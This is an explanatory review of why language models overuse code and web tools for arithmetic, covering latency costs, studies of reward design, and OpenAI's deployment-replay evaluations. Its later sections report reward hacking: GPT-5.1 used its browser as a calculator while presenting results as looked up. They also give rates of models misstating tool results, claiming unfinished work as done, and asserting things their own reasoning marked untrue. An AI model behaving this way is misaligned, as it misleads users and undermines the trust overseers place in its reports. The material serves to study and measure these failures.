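| Start the sandbox | – | 0.30 s | 0.30 s |
| Process the result, or the whole context again | – | 0.00 s | 0.21 s |
| Write the reply | – | 0.30 s | 0.30 s |
| Total | 1.00 s | 1.80 s | 2.01 s |

The call roughly doubles the time, although the model writes only 20 more tokens. For 17 + 25, which needs no working, the model could answer in about five tokens and 0.3 seconds, so the call would take six times as long. Solving the problem in text and then running code to check the result takes about 2.6 seconds.

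Eviction causes a much longer delay in long conversations. Processing a context of 50,000 tokens again would add five seconds. The text that the call leaves in the context matters far less here, since it is only 35 tokens longer than the written solution. It would matter more if the code printed a long table or an error report, because the model would have to read that text again for every later token.

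### Why counting calls or tokens misstates the cost

Most studies of tool overuse measure cost in calls or tokens. Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose a measure based on what the hardware does. They call it prefill token equivalents (PTE), and one unit is the cost of processing one input token. For a run with k turns,

PTE = Σ (Pᵢ + γ · Lᵢ · Dᵢ), summed over turns i = 1 to k.

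Pᵢ is the number of context tokens the server processes at turn i, Lᵢ is the length of the context when the model starts writing, and Dᵢ is the number of tokens the model writes. The formula assumes that the server loses the cache at every call, so Pᵢ includes the whole context. The second term grows with both Lᵢ and Dᵢ because the hardware reads the cache for the entire context for each token the model writes.

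The coefficient γ converts this memory traffic into the equivalent amount of computation:

γ = (2 · n · d · H / N) · g

Here n is the number of layers, d is the width of each layer, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and H is the ratio of the processor's peak computing speed to its memory bandwidth. The factor g accounts for designs that store a smaller cache. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers of width 8,192 and a g of 1/8. The model's γ is about 0.00175 on the Nvidia H100, the processor Su and colleagues use as their reference.

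How much a small unnecessary call adds to the PTE total depends almost entirely on whether the cache is evicted. With this γ and the assumptions above, solving 235 × 48 in text takes 2,140 PTE. Solving it through code takes about 4,270 if the cache is evicted, because the server processes the context twice. If the cache survives, the code version takes about 2,230, or 4% more than the text version.

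The formula also undercounts the computation for written tokens when the context is short. It leaves out the arithmetic the model does for each token it writes, which is at least as much as for each token it reads. As a result, for Llama-3.1-70B, a written token counts for less than an input token until the context reaches about 570 tokens. PTE is better suited to long runs with many turns than to a single sum in a short chat.

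Su and colleagues checked PTE by running DeepSeek-V3.2 on a server with 256 simultaneous requests, using questions that required web search and Python. PTE had a correlation of 0.93 with the time the model spent generating, compared with 0.63 for the total number of tokens and −0.38 for the number of written tokens. The timings excluded running the tools and sending data over the network, so they leave out part of the time a call takes. The correlations also appear to be based on fewer data points than reported. The paper gives a sample size of 100, but its p-value of 0.256 for the −0.38 correlation fits about 11 data points. A footnote refers to statistics for individual steps, so the researchers may have correlated averages for each step of a run rather than 100 separate runs.

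They also compared 13 open models with access to a Python tool on mathematics problems. The table shows averages per problem for five of these models on MATH500, a set of 500 problems.

| Model | Correct (%) | Calls | Tokens | PTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.2 | 1.84 | 1,517 | 1,659 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 79.2 | 1.02 | 3,266 | 2,861 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 83.2 | 1.02 | 7,023 | 8,406 |
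| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.8 | 2.60 | 6,363 | 18,306 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 81.4 | 1.91 | 4,210 | 28,203 |

The two Qwen3 models made the same number of calls, but the one that reasons at length had three times the PTE. GPT-OSS-120B used about twice as many tokens as Qwen3-235B-Instruct and had more than six times its PTE, with almost the same accuracy. The DeepSeek figure may be unreliable, because the model averaged 292,724 PTE on problems from the 2024 AIME competition and 21,639 on those from 2025, while its token count differed by only a third. A few extremely long runs or a mistake in the table could explain the gap.

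In 81% of its runs on MATH500, Qwen3-235B-Instruct wrote an answer before calling Python to confirm it. These runs cost 1.77 times as much as the others. In one example, a related model is given a lottery problem that asks for m + n, where m/n is a probability. The model works out 1/115 and 116 in text, checks the steps several times, drafts a program in its reasoning, and predicts its output. It then writes the program out again as a call, which returns 116.

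Some of these checks may have been useful, because the count includes runs where the first answer was wrong. The prompt may also have encouraged them. The only task prompt printed in the paper, for a different set of questions, includes an instruction to verify all calculations with Python. If the mathematics prompt contained a similar instruction, the 81% partly measures how often the model followed it.

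Su and colleagues also found that runs with wrong answers tended to have higher PTE than runs with right ones, but they don't claim that higher PTE caused the errors. Once they controlled for difficulty, the correlation between PTE and accuracy was only −0.04, which accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in accuracy.

### Agents that ran ten times slower

The waste can be much greater when a model works inside a larger agent system. Qian and colleagues tested XAgent and AgentGPT on 50 school problems that needed no tools, and both systems took about ten times as long as the GPT model alone.

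The tool calls can't be the main reason for the delay, because both systems averaged less than one call per question. Most of it probably came from their planning steps, each of which requires the model to write more text. The result is a better guide to the time an elaborate agent adds to a simple sum than to the time the Python call adds.

### When code saves tokens

Running code can also take fewer tokens and less time than working out the answer directly. The reasoning models that Kreitner and colleagues tested needed at least 5,000 tokens for a long calculation, while a Python request takes a few dozen. At the 50 tokens a second assumed above, 5,000 tokens take 100 seconds to write, so running code would save time even if the sandbox took 17 seconds to start.

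The savings are much less reliable on problems that mix calculation with other reasoning. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, tested models on nine kinds of task, including number calculation, puzzles, logic and physics. The models answered without code, by writing a single program whose output was the answer, or by calling an interpreter any number of times. The table gives the average number of tokens per problem, with the percentage of correct answers in brackets.

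| Model | No code | Single program | Repeated calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 11,942 (37.6) | 10,855 (43.0) | 15,462 (41.0) |
| Qwen3-32B | 9,160 (42.4) | 9,893 (49.9) | 11,899 (47.3) |
| Qwen3-235B | 9,160 (45.8) | 10,552 (52.8) | 14,066 (61.0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8,278 (41.9) | 8,310 (36.6) | 11,284 (55.3) |

Only Qwen3-8B used fewer tokens with code, and only when it wrote a single program. (The two larger Qwen models have identical figures without code, so one model's figures may be a copying error.) Accuracy mostly rose with code, so tokens per correct answer is a fairer measure. Writing a single program reduced that number by about 21% for Qwen3-8B and 8% for Qwen3-32B, but repeated calls raised it for all four models.

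Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that tools make reasoning more efficient. They argue this partly from the share of tokens used up to the first correct answer, which rose from 12% to 21% for Qwen3-8B with tools. The share rose mainly because the model took longer to reach that answer (1,644 tokens instead of 924), so the increase is a doubtful sign of efficiency. Some of the extra length may come from harder problems that the model could solve only with code.

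Written reasoning can also be wasteful. In the same data, Qwen3-8B without any tool wrote more than 9,000 further tokens after first reaching the correct answer. It still wrote about 9,000 when it had the tool, although an unnecessary call that ended this rechecking would save far more computation than it used. When Zhao and colleagues limited the models to fewer than about 8,000 tokens, the versions with tools did slightly worse than those without.

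### Weaker arguments on competition problems

A model can also get the right answer with code and explain it poorly. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this "Tool-Induced Myopia", in which access to an interpreter narrows the model's reasoning to what the code can compute. For example, a model asked for the smallest value of an expression may try many inputs in Python and report the smallest result it finds, without proving, as a full solution would, that no smaller value is possible. Using code only for an exact calculation, with the necessary argument in text, doesn't count as myopia.

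Researchers built PyMath, a set of 1,679 competition problems. A language model selected problems for which Python would be useful but could not provide the whole solution. The researchers tested seven models on 1,000 of them, with and without an interpreter. The average score was 37.6% without the interpreter and 43.3% with it. OpenAI's o4-mini had the largest gain, 19.3 points.

GPT-5 judged pairs of solutions by the same model to the same problem, one written with access to the interpreter and one without, and only for problems with correct final answers. It looked for unjustified steps, unsupported assumptions, invalid strategies and serious errors in calculation, and chose the solution with deeper reasoning and fewer errors. On average it preferred the no-tool solution by a small margin, in 52.4% of comparisons. But it preferred the solutions written with the tool for the models that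 gained the most accuracy, slightly for o4-mini and in 58.6% of comparisons for Claude Opus 4.

The widest gap in the other direction was for GPT-4.1-mini, whose no-tool solutions won 58.6% of the time, although the model ran code on only 16.4% of the problems. If it ran code equally often on the problems it solved, lost every comparison where it did so, and won half of the rest, the no-tool solutions would still have won only 58.2%. It is much more likely that having an interpreter available changed how the model wrote its solutions even when it ran no code, so the measured decline is probably partly an effect of offering the tool.

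Other results support a link between the calls themselves and worse reasoning. The no-tool solutions won more often on problems where the model with the interpreter made many calls, although those problems may also differ in other ways. With the tool, unjustified steps became more common in all seven models, while calculation errors became less common in four. The researchers read the 70 solutions that their measures had flagged as most suspicious and found myopia in 54% of them. Because the sample was selected this way, that figure can't be used to estimate how common myopia is overall.

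Telling GPT-4.1 in one added sentence to treat code results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically reduced the effect. Its solutions with the tool then won 52.7% of comparisons against those without it, up from 45.6%, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

These findings are weak evidence about simple arithmetic. The models failed most PyMath problems without the interpreter, so many of the calls may have been necessary. The problems also require an argument that a numerical search can replace, while 235 × 48 requires hardly any. At most, a student who wanted to see the steps would get only the answer.

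### When the code tool returns a wrong result

A model that uses a tool for a calculation it could do itself also depends on the tool's output being right. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this by secretly changing the output of a code tool. They gave 14 models 300 single-operation problems, from addition to logarithms. After each successful run, they multiplied or divided every number in the output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. For 235 × 48, a model might see 12,408 instead of 11,280.

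The models gave the altered number as their final answer 35.5% of the time. The rate was still 33.5% on problems they had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. It ranged from 49% to 60% for the four OpenAI models and was 5% for Muse Glimmer-30B and 7% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the altered number kept its sign, the models accepted it about half the time even on problems they could solve. They accepted altered numbers less often for addition than for logarithms and powers, where a wrong result is harder to spot.

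Many models seem to have detected a problem. Nearly all of them made more calls when the outputs were altered. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models, and it mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs where the models went on to give the altered number. In about two thirds or more of those runs, the reasoning also contained the correct value.

When the altered result came from the tool, six models accepted it on 39.4% of the problems they could solve, compared with only 0.2% when the user supplied the same output. The two set-ups also differed in whether the model had a tool and in how the exchange was structured, so the comparison doesn't prove that models accept results more readily from tools than from people.

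Real interpreters almost never get arithmetic wrong, so this experiment doesn't show how often unnecessary calls cause errors in practice. If an interpreter returned a wrong number once in 10,000 calls and models accepted a third of those numbers, only one answer in 30,000 would be affected. A more realistic danger is that the model writes the wrong code, as in the earlier example of `235 * 84`. The interpreter then correctly computes the wrong expression, and a model that readily accepts tool results may not notice. Instructing six models to verify suspicious results lowered their acceptance rate from 40.2% to 30.4%, but the instruction told them to verify by making more tool calls.

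## Why rewarding only correct answers encourages calls: the theory and the training curves

An outcome-only reward does not count the time and computing that calls use. Zeng and colleagues argue that this makes tool overuse the best policy for the model. Their algebra is correct, but it does not show how strongly training pushes a model towards unnecessary calls. Calls multiplied in some published training runs, settled at about one per problem in others, and almost disappeared in one.

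### When a call is worth its cost

Let R be the reward for a correct answer, c the cost of an attempt (in calls, tokens or seconds) and λ the weight on cost. The net value of an attempt is R − λc if the answer is correct and −λc if it is wrong. Suppose the model is correct with probability p₁ at cost c₁ when it calls the tool, and with probability p₀ at cost c₀ when it answers directly. On average, calling is better when

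R·p₁ − λ·c₁ > R·p₀ − λ·c₀.

Collecting the probabilities on one side and dividing by R gives Zeng and colleagues' rule:

p₁ − p₀ > (λ / R) · (c₁ − c₀)

The left side is the gain in the probability of a correct answer, and the right side is the extra cost expressed in the same units. If R is 1, λ is 0.05 and a call adds one unit of cost, the threshold is 0.05, so a call is worth making only if it prevents more than one error in 20 attempts.

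| Problem | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Gain | Best choice, threshold 0.05 | Best choice, threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 0.990 | 0.995 | 0.005 | Answer directly | Call |
| Hard product | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Call | Call |

For the simple sum, calls prevent one error in 200 attempts but lower the expected net value from 0.990 to 0.945. For the hard product, they raise it from 0.20 to 0.90.

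An outcome-only reward sets λ to zero, so the right side of the rule becomes zero. Any gain above zero then justifies a call, including the 0.005 on the simple sum. Even a gain of 0.0001 would be enough, although the model would have to make 10,000 calls on average to avoid one error.

However, the rule favours answering directly if the tool lowers accuracy, because the left side is then negative. If calls caused the losses that Zeng and colleagues measured on simple GSM8K questions, an outcome-only reward should have discouraged those calls. The lack of a penalty alone can't explain calls that lower accuracy.

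### A model that misjudges itself or the tool

Zeng and colleagues propose a second cause that could fill this gap. They assume that a model acts on estimates of its chances of success, which may be too low without the tool, too high with it, or both. Suppose its estimates for the simple sum are 0.90 without the tool and 1.00 with it. The apparent gain of 0.10 exceeds the threshold of 0.05, so the model makes the call even though the true gain is only 0.005. A large enough error would also lead a model to make calls that lower its accuracy.

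The evidence for this cause is that models called the interpreter no less often on questions they nearly always solved without it. But a model that calls out of habit, without estimating anything, would do the same. Separating the two explanations requires tests of how well models estimate their own abilities, which a later section covers.

The rule also treats each question as a single choice between two options with fixed success rates, and assumes the model picks the better one. Real training adjusts a model gradually, using a limited sample of attempts. The algebra shows which policy the reward favours, but not whether training will reach it or how many calls a model will make once it decides to use the tool.

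### How hard a small gain pushes

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, analyse a simplified version of the training process. On a given question, correct attempts become more likely and wrong ones less likely. If I is the share of attempts that contain a call, it changes at the rate

dI/dt = I · (1 − I) · (p₁ − p₀).

Calls therefore become more common only while attempts with a call succeed more often than attempts without one. When half of the attempts contain a call, that share grows at a rate of about 0.19 for the hard product and 0.00125 for the simple sum, which is about 150 times slower.

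The gap between p₁ and p₀ also shrinks during training, because wrong attempts become rarer both with and without calls. If this idealised training continues long enough, only the attempts that were correct at the start remain, in their original proportions. If half the attempts include a call at the start, that share would rise to 83% for the hard product but only to 50.1% for the simple sum. Training on simple sums alone would therefore barely change how often the model calls a tool for them.

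In practice, easy questions may have even less influence. Zeng and colleagues used DAPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares a group of attempts at the same problem and skips any group whose answers are all right or all wrong. With 16 attempts at the simple sum, half of them with a call, all 16 answers would be right about 89% of the time, and DAPO would skip the group.

Models therefore probably learn to call tools on easy questions mostly from training on harder ones, where calls help a lot. A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training that makes a call more likely on a hard multiplication can also make it more likely on a simple sum. Neither analysis includes this effect, but it could easily matter more than the gain of 0.005 on the sum itself.

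### From 2.2 to 6.8 call turns

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, first on examples of reasoning with code and then by reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward. During reinforcement learning, they tracked the models' calls on 60 AIME problems, with a limit of 16 call turns per attempt. The 7-billion-parameter model's call turns rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem.

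To judge whether so many calls were reasonable, the researchers devised a measure called tool@1024, which they describe as the average, over all problems, of the maximum number of calls required to reach a correct answer. The 1,024 is presumably the number of attempts per problem. The researchers treat this average as an upper limit on reasonable tool use, and the trained models consistently exceeded it.

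This limit is doubtful because the researchers calculated it from the models' behaviour before reinforcement learning. If the earlier model never solved a problem, there is no successful solution in which to count calls, yet that problem may need many. A trained model could also have learned longer solutions that work. Exceeding the limit shows that the model's behaviour changed, but not that the extra calls were useless.

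Accuracy also rose a great deal. The table compares the original models with the fully trained ones. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, with the average number of call turns in brackets.

| Test | 7B, original | 7B, trained | 32B, original | 32B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60.7 (1.5) | 92.3 (2.2) | 91.4 (1.0) | 94.1 (0.5) |
| AIME 2024 | 10.4 (1.4) | 40.0 (4.5) | 23.3 (1.4) | 56.9 (3.2) |
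| AIME 2025 | 2.9 (1.5) | 23.3 (8.6) | 15.0 (1.4) | 54.7 (4.1) |

Some of this improvement may come from the examples in the first stage. Even so, the 7B model's correct answers on AIME grew about as fast as its calls. It made about 21 calls per correct answer both before and after training, so by that measure its tool use didn't become less productive.

The 32B model made half as many calls on GSM8K after training, and its accuracy rose slightly. Its calls increased only on the competition problems, where it had the most to gain. Outcome-only training therefore doesn't always lead to more calls on easy questions.

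There is also good evidence that many of the 7B model's calls were avoidable. Further training with a penalty on calls reduced them by two thirds across the three tests, while average accuracy fell by only about one point. The added calls seem to have been partly useful and partly wasted, and we can't tell from the rising curve alone how many were of each kind.

Zeng and colleagues also report that models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools made 65% more calls on simple GSM8K questions than ordinary open models. Almost all of that difference comes from one model, ReTool-32B. The other three trained models averaged 0.87 calls, against 0.86 for the open models.

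### Solutions that only code makes practical

Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that calls let a model solve problems it otherwise couldn't. Their first proof uses a hypothetical function that returns an unpredictable random string of m bits. A model that can call the function gets the string, while a text-only model has to guess and succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a million for 20 bits. Reinforcement learning could hardly reinforce a solution that the text-only model almost never produces.

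Their second argument, about length, is closer to real mathematics. A short Python loop can check ten numbers or ten million without getting longer, but a model working in text has to write out every check. At ten tokens per check, the 16,384 tokens Lin and Xu allowed for each response would cover about 1,600 numbers. So for any such limit, some problems are large enough that only code is practical.

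With a length limit, an outcome-only reward also depends partly on length, because an attempt that runs out of tokens before giving an answer earns nothing. This discourages very long chains of calls, but it also discourages long written calculations, so it can favour code.

Lin and Xu tested the idea with Qwen3-8B on 512 hard competition problems, giving each version of the model 256 attempts per problem. For 15.4% of the problems, only the version with Python ever found a solution, and for 1.8%, only the text-only version did. But the Python version had also gone through reinforcement learning, and the text-only version was the original Qwen3-8B, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

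Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*. Before any reinforcement learning, they gave the same base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, many attempts at competition problems with and without code. The model solved clearly more of the problems with code.

These results make it much harder to dismiss the growth in calls on AIME problems as waste, but they have little bearing on 17 + 25, which takes only a few tokens to solve in text. Lin and Xu also assume in their proofs that a model with a tool can still answer without using it, and a model that has learned to run code on nearly every problem has largely lost that flexibility.

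### Useful and needless calls in the same attempt

A single attempt can contain both kinds of call. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from its trained model. The problem asks for the greatest four-digit number that becomes divisible by 7 whenever any one of its digits is changed to 1. The model first ran Python to find the remainders when 1000, 100, 10 and 1 are divided by 7. It then ran a search over the possible digits and found the correct answer, 5694.

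Before reinforcement learning, the model worked out the remainders of 1000, 100 and 10 correctly in text but made mistakes later and reached the wrong number. The search was therefore useful, while the call for the remainders was probably unnecessary. Because the reward depends only on the outcome, DAPO gives every token that the model wrote in a successful attempt the same credit, so it reinforces a needless call along with the useful one that follows.

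### Why other training runs differ

Feng and colleagues also used a reward based only on correctness. By the end of training, about 98% of their model's responses to AIME problems contained code, and the code was almost five times as long as before reinforcement learning. The responses still became shorter overall, going from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000. Running code almost every time was clearly a good strategy on problems this hard. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 67% after 400 training steps, compared with 40% after 1,080 steps for a version trained without code.

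Code use was similarly high in Bai and colleagues' experiments, which also rewarded only correct answers. The share of responses with code rose from over 85% to nearly 100%. The number of calls also grew, but some of that growth may reflect the limit on calls, which the researchers raised from two to four during training.

On AIME problems, the trained model's correct responses contained 1.47 pieces of code on average, and its wrong ones 2.11. Harder problems probably lead to both more calls and more wrong answers, so this difference doesn't show that extra calls cause errors. Code brought little improvement on geometry, yet the model used it on almost every problem by the end of training. Its use of code therefore looks more like a general habit than a judgment about each problem.

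Reinforcement learning also made this model do much worse when it couldn't run its code. Training of this kind can therefore make a previously unnecessary call necessary, by leaving the model less able to answer in text. Results with image tools suggest the opposite. *Tool-to-Self* (2026) found that the accuracy advantage from having the tools peaked at 6.4 points early in training and then shrank to 3.6, while the overall score kept rising. The researchers infer that the model was learning to do without some of the tools' help.

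The number of calls grew much less in the ZeroTIR experiments. These experiments, described in *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025), began with base models that had seen no special examples of tool use. Code use dipped at first and then rose along with accuracy, but the average often settled between one and two calls per response. More than 90% of the correct responses that used code included only one call, even when more were allowed. The researchers suggest that early attempts with several calls often failed because the code was poor, so training favoured a single effective call.

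The worked examples used to prepare a model for reinforcement learning can also teach unnecessary calls directly. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four numbers to reach a target. When a worked solution was already correct, they added a calculator call to confirm it. During reinforcement learning for correct answers, calls rose from below one to about one per attempt, but the habit of checking correct work came at least partly from the examples. The best version solved 66.0% of the puzzles on the first try, up from 35.8% before reinforcement learning. The calculator did help, since a model with it scored 56.6% and one without it scored 50.6% on the same training budget.

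Hu and colleagues tested the effect of the examples more directly, using questions about images and two tools, one for enlarging part of an image and one for running Python. They prepared three copies of the same model, each with a different set of examples. The examples contained one call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. All three sets also included the same 500 examples without calls. Each copy then went through the same reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward. All figures in the table are percentages.

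| Calls in the tool-using examples | Responses with a call, before → after | Accuracy with tools, after | Accuracy without tools, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7 → 75.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| Two or three | 58.5 → 20.8 | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| Four or more | 50.6 → 5.4 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

The two large declines fit the theory. Before reinforcement learning, access to the tools lowered accuracy by 15 points for the model trained on two or three calls and by 20 points for the one trained on four or more, so rewarding correct answers discouraged calls. Hu and colleagues suspect that these models called tools with too little planning, because their training examples contained much less reasoning before each call.

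The model trained on single calls is a clearer case of overuse. It used a tool on 75% of the questions, although its accuracy was the same without tools. Since it could answer 67.7% of the questions directly, it must have made an unnecessary call on at least 43% of all questions.

Models can also learn to make fewer calls in mathematics. In one of two reinforcement learning runs in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the model moved towards writing fewer and more effective pieces of code. However, the reward also penalised responses in which all the code failed, so it did not depend only on whether the answer was correct.

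### Rewards that pay for calls

A bug in the training of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rewarded tool calls themselves, which is different from not penalizing them. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, or 1.1 if the model also called a tool. A model that solves a simple sum 99% of the time without the tool then earns more on average by calling it whenever its accuracy with the tool is above 90%. This reward would favor a call that raised the error rate from 1% to 9%, while a reward for correct answers alone would discourage it.

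*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) tested a bonus of exactly this size with an image-cropping tool, and calls increased substantially compared with an outcome-only reward. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), which also covers image tools, found that a bonus for tool use raised the share of responses with a call towards 100% but improved accuracy only marginally.

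Lin and Xu wanted their model to run code earlier in its reasoning, so they first supplemented the reward for correct answers with a bonus for early calls. Training collapsed. Their algorithm scored each attempt relative to the others at the same problem, so when every answer was correct, the reward for correctness cancelled out and only the bonus remained. The algorithm then magnified the bonus to full strength and penalised about half of the correct attempts for calling later than average.

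A second version kept the bonus small compared with the signal for correctness, and training remained stable. The first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, and the average number of calls on AIME 2025 rose from 1.3 to 3.3. On one hard problem, the median rose from 2 to 13. Lin and Xu regard the new behaviour as more exploratory and found no trivial code in the responses they inspected. But accuracy didn't measurably change, so the extra calls are stronger evidence of waste than those in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy also rose.

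Models can also keep making extra tool calls after a bonus for tool use is removed. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained only for correct answers stayed near one call per question. Another model, first rewarded for using image tools and then trained only for correct answers, kept making three to five calls per question.

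## Arithmetic through tools in deployed systems

GPT-5.1 Thinking, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator and then behaved as if it had searched the web. This is the best-documented case of a public product sending arithmetic through the wrong tool. OpenAI's researchers call the behavior calculator hacking. In *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* (December 2025), Williams, Raymond and Carroll traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool.

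OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way the developers didn't intend. If sums and searches are both rewarded as uses of the web tool, the model may learn to prefer sums, because a sum returns one number while a search returns pages that the model has to read and perhaps cite. The label "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, fits this explanation. The explanation is inferred from the label and the reported bug, so the real details may differ.

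Suppose a user asks how many euros 250 dollars will buy. The model could use the browser tool to multiply 250 by an exchange rate it remembers from training, then present the result as something it looked up. The multiplication would be correct, but the user would have no reason to suspect that the rate might be a year old, which is a worse problem than the unnecessary tool call.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

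Developers often test a model before release on prompts that they wrote or selected to be difficult. Such tests are a poor guide to how often a behaviour will occur in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe an alternative that OpenAI now uses alongside them:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
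2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, check each reply for 20 known behaviours. The share of replies with a given behaviour is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, run the same checks on the new model's real replies and compare.

For behaviours such as calculator hacking, the grader also reads the new model's private reasoning, which helps it tell whether the model knew it had not searched.

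The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information and used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, traffic from other developers' software, OpenAI's coding product Codex, and conversations with attached files. Excluding attached files matters for code tools because people who upload spreadsheets often want a calculation.

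The researchers detected calculator hacking when they applied the method to GPT-5.1 after its release, so OpenAI could have found the behaviour beforehand. This was a fairly easy test because, according to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the releases it studied. In 322 of every 100,000 turns, GPT-5.4 presented as fact something it had marked as untrue in its reasoning, so calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 presumably occurred in more than one turn in about 310.

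The behaviour also didn't depend on current ChatGPT users or their requests. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of volunteers' chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 used the browser as a calculator on these old prompts at a rate similar to that in deployment, which is good evidence that the model had acquired a general habit.

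### A forecast that was wrong by a factor of 21

For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, and the observed rate was 35.2. This was the largest error among the 20 behaviours. The table compares calculator hacking with three other behaviours that involve tools or false claims about the model's work. All figures are cases per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
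|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting facts the model's reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming to have finished work it hasn't | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |

GPT-5.4's real rate of calculator hacking was 3.2 times GPT-5.2's, so assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have underestimated it by that factor. The simulation predicted a rate well below GPT-5.2's, so it underestimated the real rate by even more.

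The gap is too large to be due to chance. In 200,000 replayed conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 amounts to three or four cases, while the observed rate would have produced about 70.

Williams and colleagues consider two other explanations. People may have asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, making the old conversation openings a poor sample of the new ones, or the replay may have differed from the real product, for example in how its tools worked. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment. Any difference between those replies and the real ones must come mainly from the replay.

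Most of the error came from the replay. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfectly realistic replay, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. Different openings can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the calculator-hacking error, which leaves a factor of at least 8 for the replay. They suspect the main fault was generating the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this.

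That account is plausible but incomplete, because the paper doesn't identify which difference suppressed calculator hacking. The same replay predicted almost exactly how often GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results, even though that rate had tripled since GPT-5.2, so it can't have been unrealistic about tools in general. Perhaps the browser tool, or the text describing it to the model, differed in a way that made calculations less likely.

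The forecast is also limited as evidence about prediction before release, because the researchers registered it when GPT-5.4 was already in use. They registered a first set of forecasts in early March 2026, then improved the replay and registered a second set, which includes the 1.7, on 20 April. They did not look at the real results until 21 April.

OpenAI had also run an early version of the check for the GPT-5.4 system card in March, and concluded that the release was unlikely to increase misaligned behaviour very significantly, especially in the most concerning categories. Calculator hacking then occurred about three times as often as with GPT-5.2, though still in only about one turn in 2,800.

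### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6

The rate fell by a factor of about 30 or more between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, as one would expect if OpenAI had fixed the bug. It then tripled in GPT-5.4, which is harder to explain. Models can keep a habit after the reward for it ends, as in the experiments where they kept making extra image-tool calls after the bonus had ended. But a leftover habit should fade or stay level from one model to the next.

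Part of the rise may come from changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, rather than from the model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next, and they point out that OpenAI changes the system prompt while a model is in use. A new instruction about the web tool could change how often the model calls it without any new training.

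Later results come from simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that some rates of misaligned behaviour were higher than GPT-5.4's and others lower, and adds that the estimates are probably meaningfully biased. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports no calculator hacking when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family.

The GPT-5.6 result is less convincing because the simulation of GPT-5.4 missed about 95% of the cases. OpenAI has since changed the simulation considerably. When it replayed GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations, the typical error for misaligned behaviours was a factor of 1.5. The behaviour has probably become rare, but confirming that would require counting cases in GPT-5.6's real conversations.

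### A reward for the call itself

Unlike an outcome-only reward, the GPT-5.1 bug rewarded the tool call itself, and the model learned to make calls that earned the reward, whether or not the developers wanted them. Developers who want a model to search more should therefore be careful about rewarding search tool use, because the model can also earn that reward by using the tool for trivial sums unless the reward is designed to exclude such calls.

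The evidence for this cause is OpenAI's own diagnosis. Williams and colleagues don't report a second training run without the bug, which would have shown how much of the behaviour the bug caused. The behaviour persisted in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so it may also have other causes.

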